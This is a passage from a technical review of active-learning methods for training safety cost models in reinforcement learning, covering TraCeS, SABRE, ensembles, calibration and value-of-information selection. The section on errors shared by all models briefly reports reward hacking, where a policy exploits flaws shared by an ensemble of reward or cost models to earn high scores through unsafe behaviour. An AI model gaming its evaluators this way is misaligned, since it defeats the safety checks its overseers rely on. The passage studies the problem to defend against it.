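3. The program draws a random cost from a log-normal distribution with these parameters, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
4. The credit is e raised to the negative of that cost. The cost is always positive, so the credit always lies between 0 and 1.

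The program caps each step's cost at 7 to keep long calculations stable. It uses the same costs to train the policy and requires their average total per trajectory to stay below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This is stricter than requiring an average predicted acceptance probability of 90%. If nine trajectories in ten have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.01, the average probability is just over 90%, but the average cost is 0.46, well over the limit.

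To choose trajectories for labeling, TraCeS uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the total predicted cost divided by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}[\tilde C_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\tilde C_t]}$$

Here C̃ₜ is the random cost of step t. The variances add because, for a given trajectory and cost model, the program draws each step's noise independently. The labeler sees the trajectories with the highest CV, if they also exceed a threshold.

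Unlike mean entropy, this rule favors trajectories whose uncertainty is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose every step's standard deviation equals its mean cost. If five equal steps account for all of a trajectory's cost, its CV is 1/√5, or 0.45. If the cost is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the CV is 1/√1,000, or 0.03. TraCeS would therefore tend to pick the drive with the tight merge.

A trajectory can have a high CV even when its verdict is hardly in doubt. One with a mean cost of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has a CV of 1, although the cost model rates it as almost certainly acceptable. A trajectory with a mean cost of 0.7, or roughly even odds of being acceptable, and a standard deviation of 0.35 has a CV of only 0.5.

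It's also unclear how well the spread tracks the cost model's errors. Low and colleagues call it a measure of dispersion, not an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For a given mean cost, and ignoring the cap, extra randomness doesn't change the expected training loss for accepted trajectories and increases it for rejected ones. Training should therefore shrink the spread wherever there are enough labels. A wide spread could then point to behavior the labels haven't covered, but the network won't necessarily produce a wide spread on unfamiliar behavior.

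### TraCeS with few, noisy and human labels

Low and colleagues compared the selection rule with random selection on 12 simulated tasks. Both versions used TraCeS and had 1,000 labeled trajectories per run, and the true cost limit was 25. The table shows average results for four of the tasks.

| Task | Cost, random | Cost, highest CV | Reward, random | Reward, highest CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 31.1 | 18.0 | 1,293 | 1,426 |
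| BallRun | 30.8 | 24.3 | 402 | 414 |
| Walker2d | 18.9 | 22.6 | 1,361 | 1,657 |
| PointCircle2 | 17.0 | 22.1 | 40.8 | 39.5 |

Random selection exceeded the cost limit on Hopper and BallRun, while CV selection stayed below it on all 12 tasks. BallRun is the clearer case, because Hopper's costs under random selection varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 22.7). CV selection also earned more reward on ten tasks. On four of those ten, it also had a higher cost, so part of the gain may come from running closer to the limit. On PointCircle2, it earned less reward and had a higher cost.

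This suggests a modest advantage for CV selection. Most of TraCeS's success with few labels seems to come from how it learns. Under the same cap of 1,000, a simpler baseline that estimates a cost for each step and a threshold kept its average cost below 25 on only two of the 12 tasks. TraCeS did so on ten, even with randomly chosen trajectories.

The cap also reduced reward. On Walker2d, TraCeS earned 1,657 with 1,000 labeled trajectories and 2,211 when it could use about 5,700. Individual runs can also exceed the cost limit even when the average is below it. On PointCircle2, the average cost was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that large means at least one run exceeded the limit of 25.

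Low and colleagues tested noisy labels by flipping a share of the verdicts at random, both in the labeled data used to pretrain the cost model and in the labels collected during training. The budget was again 1,000 trajectories per run. The table shows the average true cost.

| Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
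| 10% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 17.2 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that costs stay near or below the limit with up to 10% noise. That holds for three of the four tasks, but Hopper's cost was already 33.9 with 5% noise. With 20% noise, three tasks exceeded the limit, though AntRun only slightly. Reward mostly fell too, from 494 to 310 on AntRun. These runs weren't compared with random selection, so they don't show whether the CV rule still helps when labels are unreliable.

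The human study used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. An annotator judged whether the runner fell within 150 steps, and the agent learned only from those judgments, without the usual reward. Each method had three runs, with 100 labeled trajectories in each. The annotator then judged new trajectories without knowing which method had produced them. The runner avoided falling in 66.7% of the trajectories from TraCeS, 50.0% of those from RLSF and 33.3% of those from the simpler baseline.

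With three runs and standard deviations of 17.0 points for TraCeS and 8.2 for RLSF, the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The study also compares complete methods, so it can't show how much the selection rule contributed. Falls are easy to recognize, whereas people may often disagree about whether an overtake was too risky.

### When confidence is a poor guide

The main objection to uncertainty sampling is that a neural network can be confident and wrong. A cost model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the states with p = 0.8 are safe. If a cost model gives a dangerous overtake in fog p = 0.98, uncertainty sampling will pass over it for less certain cases. Hassan and Alikhani warn that a classifier can become "confidently wrong" on examples it then never queries.

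Miscalibration can distort the ranking when it is uneven, for example when the model is well calibrated on clear roads but overconfident in fog. If the model is instead uniformly overconfident, with all its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), twice as large as they should be, every p moves away from ½. Individual states still keep their order, so the rule makes the same queries.

Even uniform overconfidence can change the ranking of whole trajectories. If the log-odds in the earlier driving example were four times as large, 0.95 would become 0.99999, and the second drive's mean entropy would fall from 0.20 to about 0.0001. The drive with the tight merge would stay at 0.0035 and would now rank first.

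Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) studied the problem in image classification in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*. Halfway through labeling pictures of clothing, least-confidence selection had reached 76.0% accuracy and random selection 75.6%. They attribute the small difference to poor calibration. But least confidence was 1.7 points ahead by the end, and it finished about two points ahead on three other image datasets. Miscalibration seems to have made uncertainty sampling less effective, but still better than random selection.

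The results are worse in a setting closer to training an agent. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on math problems, supplying correct answers for only 20% of them. For the rest, they treated the model's most common answer as correct. The table shows average test scores for three ways of choosing that 20%.

| Model size (parameters) | Random | Highest entropy of answers | Selection by average response probability |
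|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| 4 billion | 32.2 | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| 8 billion | 35.5 | 36.9 | 36.2 |

Neither uncertainty rule consistently beat random selection. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, its entropy is low, so the problem is unlikely to get a correct label, and training reinforces the mistake. A cost model can reinforce mistakes in a similar way, because its predictions train the policy on all the behavior nobody has labeled. But these findings may not apply to safety labels, because math problems have definite answers.

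One response is to calibrate the model with temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one constant, chosen using labels held back from training. Bui and colleagues tried this with a fifth of the labels held back, and accuracy dropped because the model had fewer examples to learn from. For a cost model with two classes, dividing by one constant doesn't change the ranking of single states, though it can change the ranking of trajectories.

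Bui and colleagues propose another rule that first queries the examples with the highest estimated calibration error and uses uncertainty to break ties. On the clothing pictures, it reached 81.9% accuracy, against 79.6% for least confidence. The error for an unlabeled example is estimated from labeled examples with similar predictions. This seriously limits the rule for a cost model with two classes, because any two states with the same p get the same estimate. If 98% of the labeled clear-road states with p = 0.98 were safe, a dangerous foggy state with p = 0.98 would also get a low estimated error.

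Another response is to have the model output a distribution, as TraCeS does, so that its uncertainty estimate doesn't depend on p alone. A state with a high predicted chance of being safe could then still be queried if the spread is wide. But the spread also comes from a neural network, and it can be too narrow where the prediction is wrong.

### Ambiguous cases that use up the budget

Even with a perfectly calibrated model, choosing states by entropy can waste labels on ambiguous cases, such as the lane change that careful labelers split on evenly. After 100 labels, the observed share of "safe" verdicts will usually be between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the entropy above 0.67. A state with p = 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61, so this rule would keep choosing the lane change over it, even if a few labels would settle whether that state is safe.

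Segment labels can have the same effect even when they are all correct. In the analysis by Chirra and colleagues, a safe state that appears equally often in safe and unsafe segments has an ideal prediction of exactly 0.5. An entropy rule would keep selecting trajectories that contain many such states. This may have hurt the entropy baseline's performance in the Biased Pendulum comparison, where each label covered a whole episode.

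The CV rule may be less vulnerable, because training can teach the model that a case has even odds and still shrink the spread around that prediction. The TraCeS benchmarks don't test this, since their scripted labels follow a fixed cost limit. Ensembles can also separate the two kinds of doubt. Predictions that are all 0.5 indicate an ambiguous case, while confident predictions that conflict indicate missing knowledge.

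Near-duplicates, which novelty sampling filters out, can also use up the budget. If ten drives contain the same doubtful overtake, all ten score highly until the cost model retrains. TraCeS retrains only after selecting at least 20 new trajectories, and its score doesn't penalize similarity, so one batch could contain many versions of the same event.

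## Disagreement: showing behavior on which candidate safety rules differ

A single cost model can assign high probability to a wrong label, and its probabilities then don't reveal the error. Selection by disagreement compares candidate safety rules that all fit the labels so far, and shows the labeler behavior that some of these rules classify as safe and others as unsafe. In theory the candidates are all the rules that fit, but in practice they are a handful of neural networks.

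### Where a label can still settle something

The designer first fixes a class of candidate rules, F. Each rule in F marks every pair of state and action as safe or unsafe. Once the labeler has judged a collection D of such pairs, the version space V(D) is the set of rules in F that match every label. Bennett and colleagues define the region of disagreement for an action a as the states on which at least two surviving rules conflict:

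$$\mathrm{RD}^a(D)=\{s:\ f(s,a)\neq f'(s,a)\ \text{for some}\ f,f'\in V(D)\}$$

*Activized Learning* (2011) explains that labeling a behavior adds no information when all the remaining candidate rules agree on it. If the candidate set F contains the true rule and every label is correct, labeling never eliminates the true rule. Any label the remaining rules agree on must therefore be correct, so the program can infer it without asking a labeler.

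In the simplest case, positions lie on a line from 0 to 1, and every position above an unknown threshold is unsafe. If the labeler has approved 0.4 and rejected 0.9, the remaining candidate rules are those with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, and that interval is the region of disagreement.

Querying the midpoint each time halves that stretch, as in the Point Circle example. Seven labels shrink it from 1 to 1/128, which locates the threshold to within 0.01. Choosing positions at random takes far more labels, because most of them land where the answer is already certain. After n random labels, the gap around the threshold averages about 2/(n + 1), so reaching 0.01 takes about 200 labels. For a precision of 0.001, halving needs 10 labels and random choice about 2,000. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as the standard example of the gain from active learning. For an allowed error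 of ε, the number of random labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, while halving needs only about log₂(1/ε).

The CAL algorithm from 1994, on which Bennett and colleagues build, doesn't need the exact midpoint. It goes through random candidates and requests a label whenever one falls in the region of disagreement. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere, this takes about ten labels on average to reach 0.01. But CAL has to pass over many candidates to find those ten, because when the region is 0.01 wide, only one candidate in a hundred falls inside it. The algorithm therefore saves labels, but the agent still has to produce nearly as much behavior as before.

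Verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" also leave a wider region where candidate rules can differ than numerical ratings would. If the labeler has approved everything up to 0.3 and rejected everything from 0.8, the boundary could lie anywhere in between. If a sensor instead measured the safety margin, and the margin fell in a straight line, a program could fit the line and estimate where it crosses zero without any readings from the middle. Bennett and colleagues show that this works even when the readings are noisy.

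*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses noisy numerical readings to find the best safe option in a list. The method stops refining an option's safety estimate once the option is clearly safe, clearly unsafe, or clearly worse than another option already confirmed as safe. The region of disagreement has no equivalent of the last test, so it includes every behavior whose safety is unresolved, even behavior that no good policy would use.

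### SABRE: steering the agent toward open questions

Bennett and colleagues apply the region of disagreement to an agent in training. Their algorithm, SABRE (SAfe Binary-feedback REinforcement learning), starts with one policy known to be safe. For the vacuum-cleaning robot, this could be standing still. SABRE then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the actions that every surviving rule classifies as safe. A policy that takes only these actions is certain to be safe. The program holds this set of policies fixed for one epoch.
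2. It replaces the task's reward with a temporary one, which is 1 in any state where the surviving rules disagree about some action and 0 elsewhere.
3. It trains a policy on the temporary reward, choosing only from the safe set.
4. The agent follows that policy for a fixed number of episodes.
5. The labeler judges every disputed action in the states the agent observed.
6. The program discards the rules that the answers contradict and returns to step 2. After a set number of repeats, it begins a new epoch at step 1, usually with a larger set of safe policies.
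7. After the last epoch, it trains a policy on the task's real reward, still using only actions that every surviving rule classifies as safe.

Step 2 is the main difference from novelty and uncertainty sampling, which choose from whatever behavior the agent produces. SABRE sends the agent to places where a label is useful. Bennett and colleagues also considered letting the agent pursue its ordinary reward and having it switch to the safe policy and request a label whenever it reached a disputed state. They rejected this because nothing would control how fast the region of disagreement shrinks or how many labels the agent needs.

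In step 5, the labeler judges actions the agent has not taken. If a robot is at the top of the stairs, the labeler can label rolling forward "unsafe" before the robot tries it. This lets SABRE learn about dangers without causing them, but the labeler must be able to tell from a recorded state what each possible action would do.

At first, the robot may only be able to stand still while the labeler judges the moves available from its dock. It can then use the approved moves to go further in the next epoch. The theorem therefore uses as many epochs as an episode has steps. After h epochs, the labels have settled almost all questions about the first h actions of any safe policy.

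### Few labels, many episodes

The theorem says that, with high probability, SABRE's final policy earns within ε of the best policy that never acts unsafely. Safety itself is certain, both during training and afterward, as long as the assumptions hold. Up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$\text{labels}\ \sim\ A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,\theta^2\,d_{VC}\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon},\qquad \text{episodes}\ \sim\ \frac{H^4\,d_\Pi\,\theta^2\,d_{VC}}{\epsilon}+\text{training episodes}$$

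A is the number of actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode. d_Π is the number of policies needed to cover everything that safe policies can reach, d_VC measures how rich the class of rules is, and θ is the disagreement coefficient. "Training episodes" are those the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm uses to learn each policy.

Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the logarithm in the label bound but multiplies the first term for episodes by 100. Training episodes can increase 10,000-fold, because the paper's example algorithm for problems with a small, fixed list of states needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε². SABRE is therefore attractive where episodes are easy to run and labels are hard to get, as in a simulator.

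The disagreement coefficient measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the surviving rules get closer to the truth. Let B(r) be the set of rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of states, and let DIS(B(r)) be the states on which any two of them conflict. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a formal definition of the coefficient, which is essentially

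$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(r))\big)}{r}$$

In the threshold example, rules within r of the truth have thresholds at most r to either side of the true threshold. They disagree on a stretch 2r wide, so θ is 2. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains that a problem is easy when good rules disagree on only a small fraction of examples, because the algorithm can then concentrate on those examples.

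The coefficient can also be unbounded. Suppose everything is safe, but each candidate rule marks one short interval as unsafe, and that interval could be anywhere. Rules that are wrong on 1% of positions can together disagree about every position, so the ratio at r = 0.01 is 100, and it keeps growing as r shrinks. Safety designers worry about small dangers that could be anywhere, and in such cases disagreement does little to narrow down which behaviors to show.

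For an agent, the coefficient also depends on the policy, because each policy visits different states. Bennett and colleagues assume a single finite bound that holds for every safe policy and every step. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) studies the related problem of learning one rule that must work on several distributions. An existing bound for this problem includes the square of the largest coefficient, so an active learner could need more labels than a passive one when that coefficient is large.

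Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial environment with four actions and five steps per episode. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, the agent never took an unsafe action, and its final return was close to the maximum of 2.8. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 labels per run if the percentage counts only the actions taken, or about 280 if it counts all four actions in every state.

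This run shows that the algorithm can work, but it gives little evidence of how many labels disagreement saves. The only comparison was with an agent trained on reward alone, which used no labels and took many unsafe actions. No version of SABRE requested labels for random states. The environment also suited the method, because one path gave little reward but revealed the safety rule quickly, and SABRE's temporary reward leads the agent down such paths. The true safety rule and all the candidates were linear, so the program could test for disagreement exactly by solving two small optimization problems for each state and action, which is not possible with neural networks.

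### When the assumptions fail

SABRE needs a policy that is safe everywhere. Standing still is safe for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car in a highway lane. Bennett and colleagues suggest ending the episode early or handing control to an expert. Handing over control requires a person on call during training, which labeling between episodes was meant to avoid.

The class F must also contain the true rule. Suppose the candidates are straight-line limits on speed and distance, while the true limit is curved. The remaining lines may all classify an unsafe fast approach as safe, and SABRE would then treat it as proven safe without requesting a label. More labels may eventually contradict every line and leave the version space empty. Read literally, the definition then makes every policy safe, because no remaining rule marks it unsafe. Any real implementation would have to detect this and stop.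 Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on a correct class a major limitation.

Labels must be free of errors, since one wrong answer permanently discards the true rule. In the halving example, suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the labeler wrongly rejects 0.5. Every later query lies below 0.5, and the correct answers there are all consistent with a threshold just under 0.5. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, seven answers include at least one error 30% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer cuts this to 5% but requires 21 labels. Repetition won't help if the labeler makes the same mistake each time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their newer method also assumes human feedback is free of noise and inconsistency.

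Finally, the labeler can judge only states the agent has visited. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows how much such a restriction can increase the number of labels needed to learn a linear rule on points drawn from a normal distribution in d dimensions. If the boundary passes through the center, so that half the points lie on each side, about d·log(1/ε) labels are enough to reach error rate ε. If only a small share p of points is unsafe, the learner needs about 1/p labels to find one unsafe point. Finding one gives little help in finding the next, because random points in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. Unless the pool of unlabeled points is exponentially large, the learner needs roughly d/p labels, which is hardly better than labeling at random.

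Suppose a cost model uses d = 20 features, and a fraction p = 1/500 of states are unsafe. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner that chooses from a fixed pool needs about 10,000 labels. If the learner can ask about any point, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs only about 1/p + d labels, or 520. Starting with a few examples of unsafe points reduces this to about 20. Simulated scenes might let the learner ask about any point, and recordings of past accidents might supply the unsafe examples.

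SABRE steers the agent, so it isn't limited to a fixed pool of behaviors, but the rarity of unsafe states still affects its label bound, which contains the square of the disagreement coefficient θ. If each candidate rule marks one state in 500 as unsafe, any two rules differ on at most 2 states in 500. But for nearly every state, some of these rules disagree, so θ is at least about 250.

### Noisy labels and imperfect rules

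Theorists call learning agnostic when no candidate rule matches all the labels, either because the labels are noisy or because the class of candidates doesn't contain a correct rule. An algorithm then can't discard a rule for contradicting one label. It keeps every rule whose error rate exceeds the lowest by no more than chance could explain, so the region of disagreement shrinks more slowly.

The halving example's large savings generally disappear when even the best rule makes errors. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives a bound on the expected number of labels that includes the best rule's error rate times the number of examples seen, and notes that this term is unavoidable in the worst case. If the best available rule is wrong on 5% of an agent's behavior, then 100,000 observed states could require about 5,000 labels, still far fewer than one per state. Earlier general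 bounds multiplied the main term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar factor, which could cancel the saving. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removed that factor from the main term and proved that every class of rules benefits from active learning. In the main term, active learning needs only a fraction of the labels that random choice needs, and that fraction is proportional to the best rule's error rate, so the saving shrinks as that rule is wrong more often.

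These results do not imply that a program should query everything in the region of disagreement. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) constructs cases in which querying that region uniformly at random performs poorly. This is plausible because a state belongs to the region even if only one of a million surviving rules classifies it differently from the rest. Labeling such a state will usually eliminate only that rule, while labeling a state on which the rules split evenly eliminates about half of them. Bennett and colleagues likewise list a more selective strategy as a way to reduce the number of labels SABRE needs.

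Another approach lets the learned rule abstain. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes an algorithm that leaves a case undecided when the two labels are about equally likely. This avoids wasting queries on noise, and the algorithm provably needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning. A cost model with this option could mark the moderately quick lane change as undecided, and the designer could have the agent avoid it. The agent would give up some reward, but the available queries wouldn't be used up on a question that labelers can't answer.

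### Ensembles in place of all possible rules

Researchers train several cost models on the same set of labels, starting each from different random weights and sometimes giving each a different sample of the labels. They use the spread of the models' predictions, called ensemble disagreement, as a proxy for the region of disagreement because no one can list every neural network that fits the labels.

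There are several ways to measure the spread. The simplest is the vote: how many models classify the state as safe and how many as unsafe. Another is the variance of their predicted probabilities. A third is mutual information, the basis of a method called BALD. For K models with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

Here H is the entropy and p̄ is the average prediction. The first term is the ensemble's total uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was correct. The difference is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is correct.

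The table works through five invented cases with four models each.

| Case | Predicted probability of "safe" | Vote (safe–unsafe) | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change that divides labelers | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 4–0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake in fog | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 2–2 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Slightly tight merge | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 2–2 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
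| Unfamiliar junction | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 4–0 | 0.0025 | 0.036 |
| Sudden braking, wrongly approved by all | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 4–0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores are low for the lane change, which entropy would rank near the top. The vote gives the foggy overtake and the merge the same score, though the models' predictions differ strongly on the first and barely on the second. Variance rates the merge and the junction equally, but mutual information rates the junction seven times higher because two models predict a real chance of danger there and the other two predict none. This makes mutual information the most useful of the three scores for rare dangers. None of the scores flags the last case.

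How researchers build the ensemble may matter less than whether they use one. *ATLAS* (2026), a system that chooses scientific experiments, compared three ways of picking ensemble members, including one that approximated the version space and one suited to BALD, while trying to recover the learning rule of a simulated agent. The overall tests found no significant difference among the three. The BALD version was ahead of the default after 50 experiments, but this is weak evidence because it is a single comparison and the overall test was inconclusive.

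A score that includes disagreement can still rank a pair on which the models agree completely above one on which they are evenly split. *UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs of segments for comparison by adding the ensemble's average probability that the first segment is better to the standard deviation of that probability across the models. With four models, a pair scores 0.99 if all of them give 0.99, but 0.95 if two give 0.95 and two give 0.05.

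An ensemble of K models takes about K times as much computation as a single model, both to train and to score the pool, but a small ensemble can miss many disagreements. Suppose 10% of the networks that training could produce would classify a certain state as unsafe. An ensemble of three would contain no such network 73% of the time, compared with 59% for an ensemble of five and 12% for an ensemble of twenty.

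### How ensemble selection compares with random choice

Most tests of ensemble disagreement come from preference learning, in which people compare clips, and the results have been mixed. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, disagreement did worse than random choice in some tasks. In *B-Pref*, ensemble disagreement and entropy generally beat random choice, but schemes that spread queries widely over the pool did not.

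Newer results suggest that the benefit depends on how much the model has already learned. *RENEW* (2026) used an ensemble of three to choose comparisons for a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. It compared this with uniform selection using the same number of labels. Choosing by ensemble helped improve a model already trained on recorded data, because its uncertainty was concentrated where those data were sparse. It gave little advantage to a model trained from scratch, which was about equally uncertain everywhere.

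The same is likely to hold for a cost model. Before the first labels arrive, the members of an ensemble differ mainly in their random starting weights, so their disagreements carry no information about danger. A project could start by labeling randomly chosen behaviors, or it could pretrain on existing labels, as Li and colleagues do before adding small batches of labels during training. A rule based on disagreement might be most useful at that second stage.

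Tests of other uncertainty rules have also found small gains. *LEMUR* (2026) compared uniform selection with an entropy rule that picked the most uncertain pairs of segments from a pool ten times as large. The entropy rule was modestly better. The paper concludes that how much behavior each query covers matters more than which segments the labeler sees.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of responses for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Their active method picked the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then the response pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. It barely improved how often the trained model's answers won comparisons, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The authors suggest that a pretrained model needs little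 steering, so a random sample of its own responses is already informative.

Random selection had one serious weakness in those experiments. When the smaller Gemma-2B model was trained for harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points under random selection (standard deviation 15.90) but rose by 0.06 under active selection (standard deviation 0.36). A few collapsed runs caused the large spread under random selection. For safety work, avoiding an occasional collapse may matter more than a slightly better average, though Oh and colleagues found much smaller gaps between the two methods with two other models.

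Noisy feedback can undo the gains from selection. It sharply reduced performance on two manipulation tasks for both *SENIOR* (2025), a robot-learning method with a query-selection component, and a competing selection method.

Even if selecting for disagreement clearly beat random selection, disagreement might not be the cause. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that prompts with high disagreement may also produce longer responses, or ones that hit a length limit. The paper therefore proposes extra control groups, including one that matches the ensemble's initial scores without selecting for disagreement, but its pilot includes only the random control. Similarly, drives on which the models disagree may simply be more eventful. An experiment would need to compare them with equally eventful drives on which the models agree to show that disagreement itself helps.

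None of these tests fit a cost model to safe/unsafe verdicts, so they are indirect evidence about safety labels. Disagreement could be more valuable in safety labeling for two reasons. Unsafe behavior is often rare, so labeling randomly chosen behavior wastes more effort, and a cost model for a new robot usually starts with far less relevant information than a pretrained language model. But both conditions also make the ensemble less reliable.

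### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals an error only if at least one member avoids it. Suppose each of five models misses 10% of dangerous states. If their errors were independent, all five would miss only one dangerous state in 100,000. If their errors were identical, all five would miss one in ten, and the selection rule would flag none of those states.

Errors are far from independent because the models share so much. They train on the same labels, so they all learn from the same labeling mistakes. If a safe state repeatedly appears in segments labeled unsafe, every model learns to classify it as unsafe. The models usually have the same architecture and receive the same inputs. If the state doesn't record whether the road is icy, no model can distinguish an icy bend from a dry one. They also tend to extrapolate in the same way. If every labeled overtake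 took place in clear weather, all the models may rely on the distance to oncoming cars and confidently classify an overtake in fog as safe.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models against ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's responses. The ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But the ensembles still allowed some reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores through flaws in the scoring, because all members made similar errors. For cost models, this suggests varying more than the random starting weights, for example by using different architectures, sensors or pretraining data.

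Shared errors become more dangerous during training because the agent learns to favor behaviors that earn high reward, including unsafe ones that the models miss. If all five models approve a fast but unsafe overtake, the agent can use it more often without triggering a single query. Correcting the error also requires an outside labeler. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* labels the selected pairs with the ensemble's average, so any mistake that all the judges share enters the training data as a correct answer.

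As with novelty sampling, asking about whole trajectories offers some protection against errors that all the models share. If the models disagree about a merge, the labeler may also notice an unsafe overtake in the same drive that every model rated safe, whereas a query about a single state would show only the merge. If the labeler judges each segment separately, the overtake gets its own "unsafe" label, which contradicts all the models.

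## Possible harm: choosing queries by what a mistake would cost

Entropy and ensemble disagreement measure how uncertain a model is, but not how much harm its mistakes could cause. A cost model may predict a 50% chance that a car will clip a traffic cone and a 2% chance that it will hit a cyclist. An entropy rule would show the labeler the cone case, although a mistake about the cyclist would be far worse. Rules based on possible harm weight uncertainty by the harm a mistake could cause.

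### What a label is worth to a decision

As in the earlier example of the car behind a truck, a label is worth the expected improvement in the decision it informs. Suppose the agent can either go ahead or take a detour that costs it a in lost reward. Let q be the probability that going ahead is unsafe, and L the cost if it is. Without a label, the agent takes the cheaper option, at an expected cost of a or qL. With a correct label, it pays nothing when going ahead is safe, and the smaller of a and L when it isn't. The label is therefore worth

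$$V=\min(a,\,qL)-q\,\min(a,\,L)$$

The table gives the cyclist a cost of 1,000 and the cone a cost of 1.

| State | q | L | Entropy | Expected cost qL | V if the detour costs 0.5 | V if it costs 5 | V if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the cyclist | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 19 |
| Passing the cone | 0.50 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The cone's entropy is about seven times the cyclist's, but the label on the cyclist is worth more at any detour cost between 0 and 1,000. If the detour costs 5, the label on the cone is worth nothing, because the car should go ahead even if it is certain to clip the cone.

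The label on the cyclist helps in different ways depending on the detour cost. If the detour costs 5, the car would take it if there were no label, so the label mainly prevents needless detours. If the detour costs 50, the car would go ahead if there were no label, so the label prevents collisions. The formula treats both benefits alike, but a designer who puts safety first may value preventing collisions more.

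Expected cost alone is a poor shortcut because it gives the highest score to behavior the model already classifies as certainly disastrous. If q is 1 and L is 1,000, the expected cost is 1,000, but the label is worth nothing. A better shortcut is q(1 − q)L, which is the most the label could be worth at any detour cost. It gives 19.6 for the cyclist, 0.25 for the cone and 0 for the certain disaster.

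Both shortcuts require a value for L, which safe/unsafe labels don't provide. Labelers would mark both a scraped cone and an injured cyclist "unsafe", so a cost model trained on these labels can estimate q but not L. The designer has to supply the severity or ask labelers to grade it.

### Inspecting a structure when the answer could change the repair

Engineers can sometimes do the whole calculation because a maintenance decision involves few options. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) studies a classifier that uses sensor data to estimate how damaged a structure is. An engineer labels the data by inspecting the structure. The program orders an inspection when the expected value of perfect information (V for a label that is certain to be correct) exceeds the cost of the inspection.

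In their synthetic example, a repair costs 30 and an inspection 7. Full operation at the next time step is worth 10, reduced operation 5, and structural failure −75. Combining these figures with the paper's probabilities of further damage gives the expected value of each choice:

| True condition | Do nothing | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 9.5 | −20.0 |
| Minor damage | 5.0 | −20.0 |
| Significant damage | −11.0 | −20.1 |
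| Critical damage | −75.0 | −20.9 |

If the classifier is evenly split between "undamaged" and "minor damage", an inspection is worth nothing, because doing nothing is best in both cases. If it is evenly split between "significant" and "critical", an inspection is worth about 4.5, which is less than it costs. The risk of failure is so high that the engineers should repair without inspecting. When the damage is either significant or critical, an inspection is worth its cost only if the probability of critical damage is between about 13% and 23%, whereas an entropy rule would give inspection the highest priority at 50%.

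Hughes and colleagues ran this example 1,000 times. Choosing inspections by their value improved the program's maintenance decisions faster than choosing them at random. Later those decisions got slightly worse, and choosing at random produced better ones. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to sampling bias, meaning that the labels chosen by value no longer represented the data as a whole.

The same pattern appeared in a year of measurements from the Z24, a Swiss highway bridge that researchers damaged in stages before its demolition. The program requested inspections most often when the bridge was undamaged but its readings were close to the boundary between doing nothing and repairing. It rarely requested them for advanced damage, the most harmful condition, because the need for repair was already obvious.

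### Choosing labels by their effect on the policy

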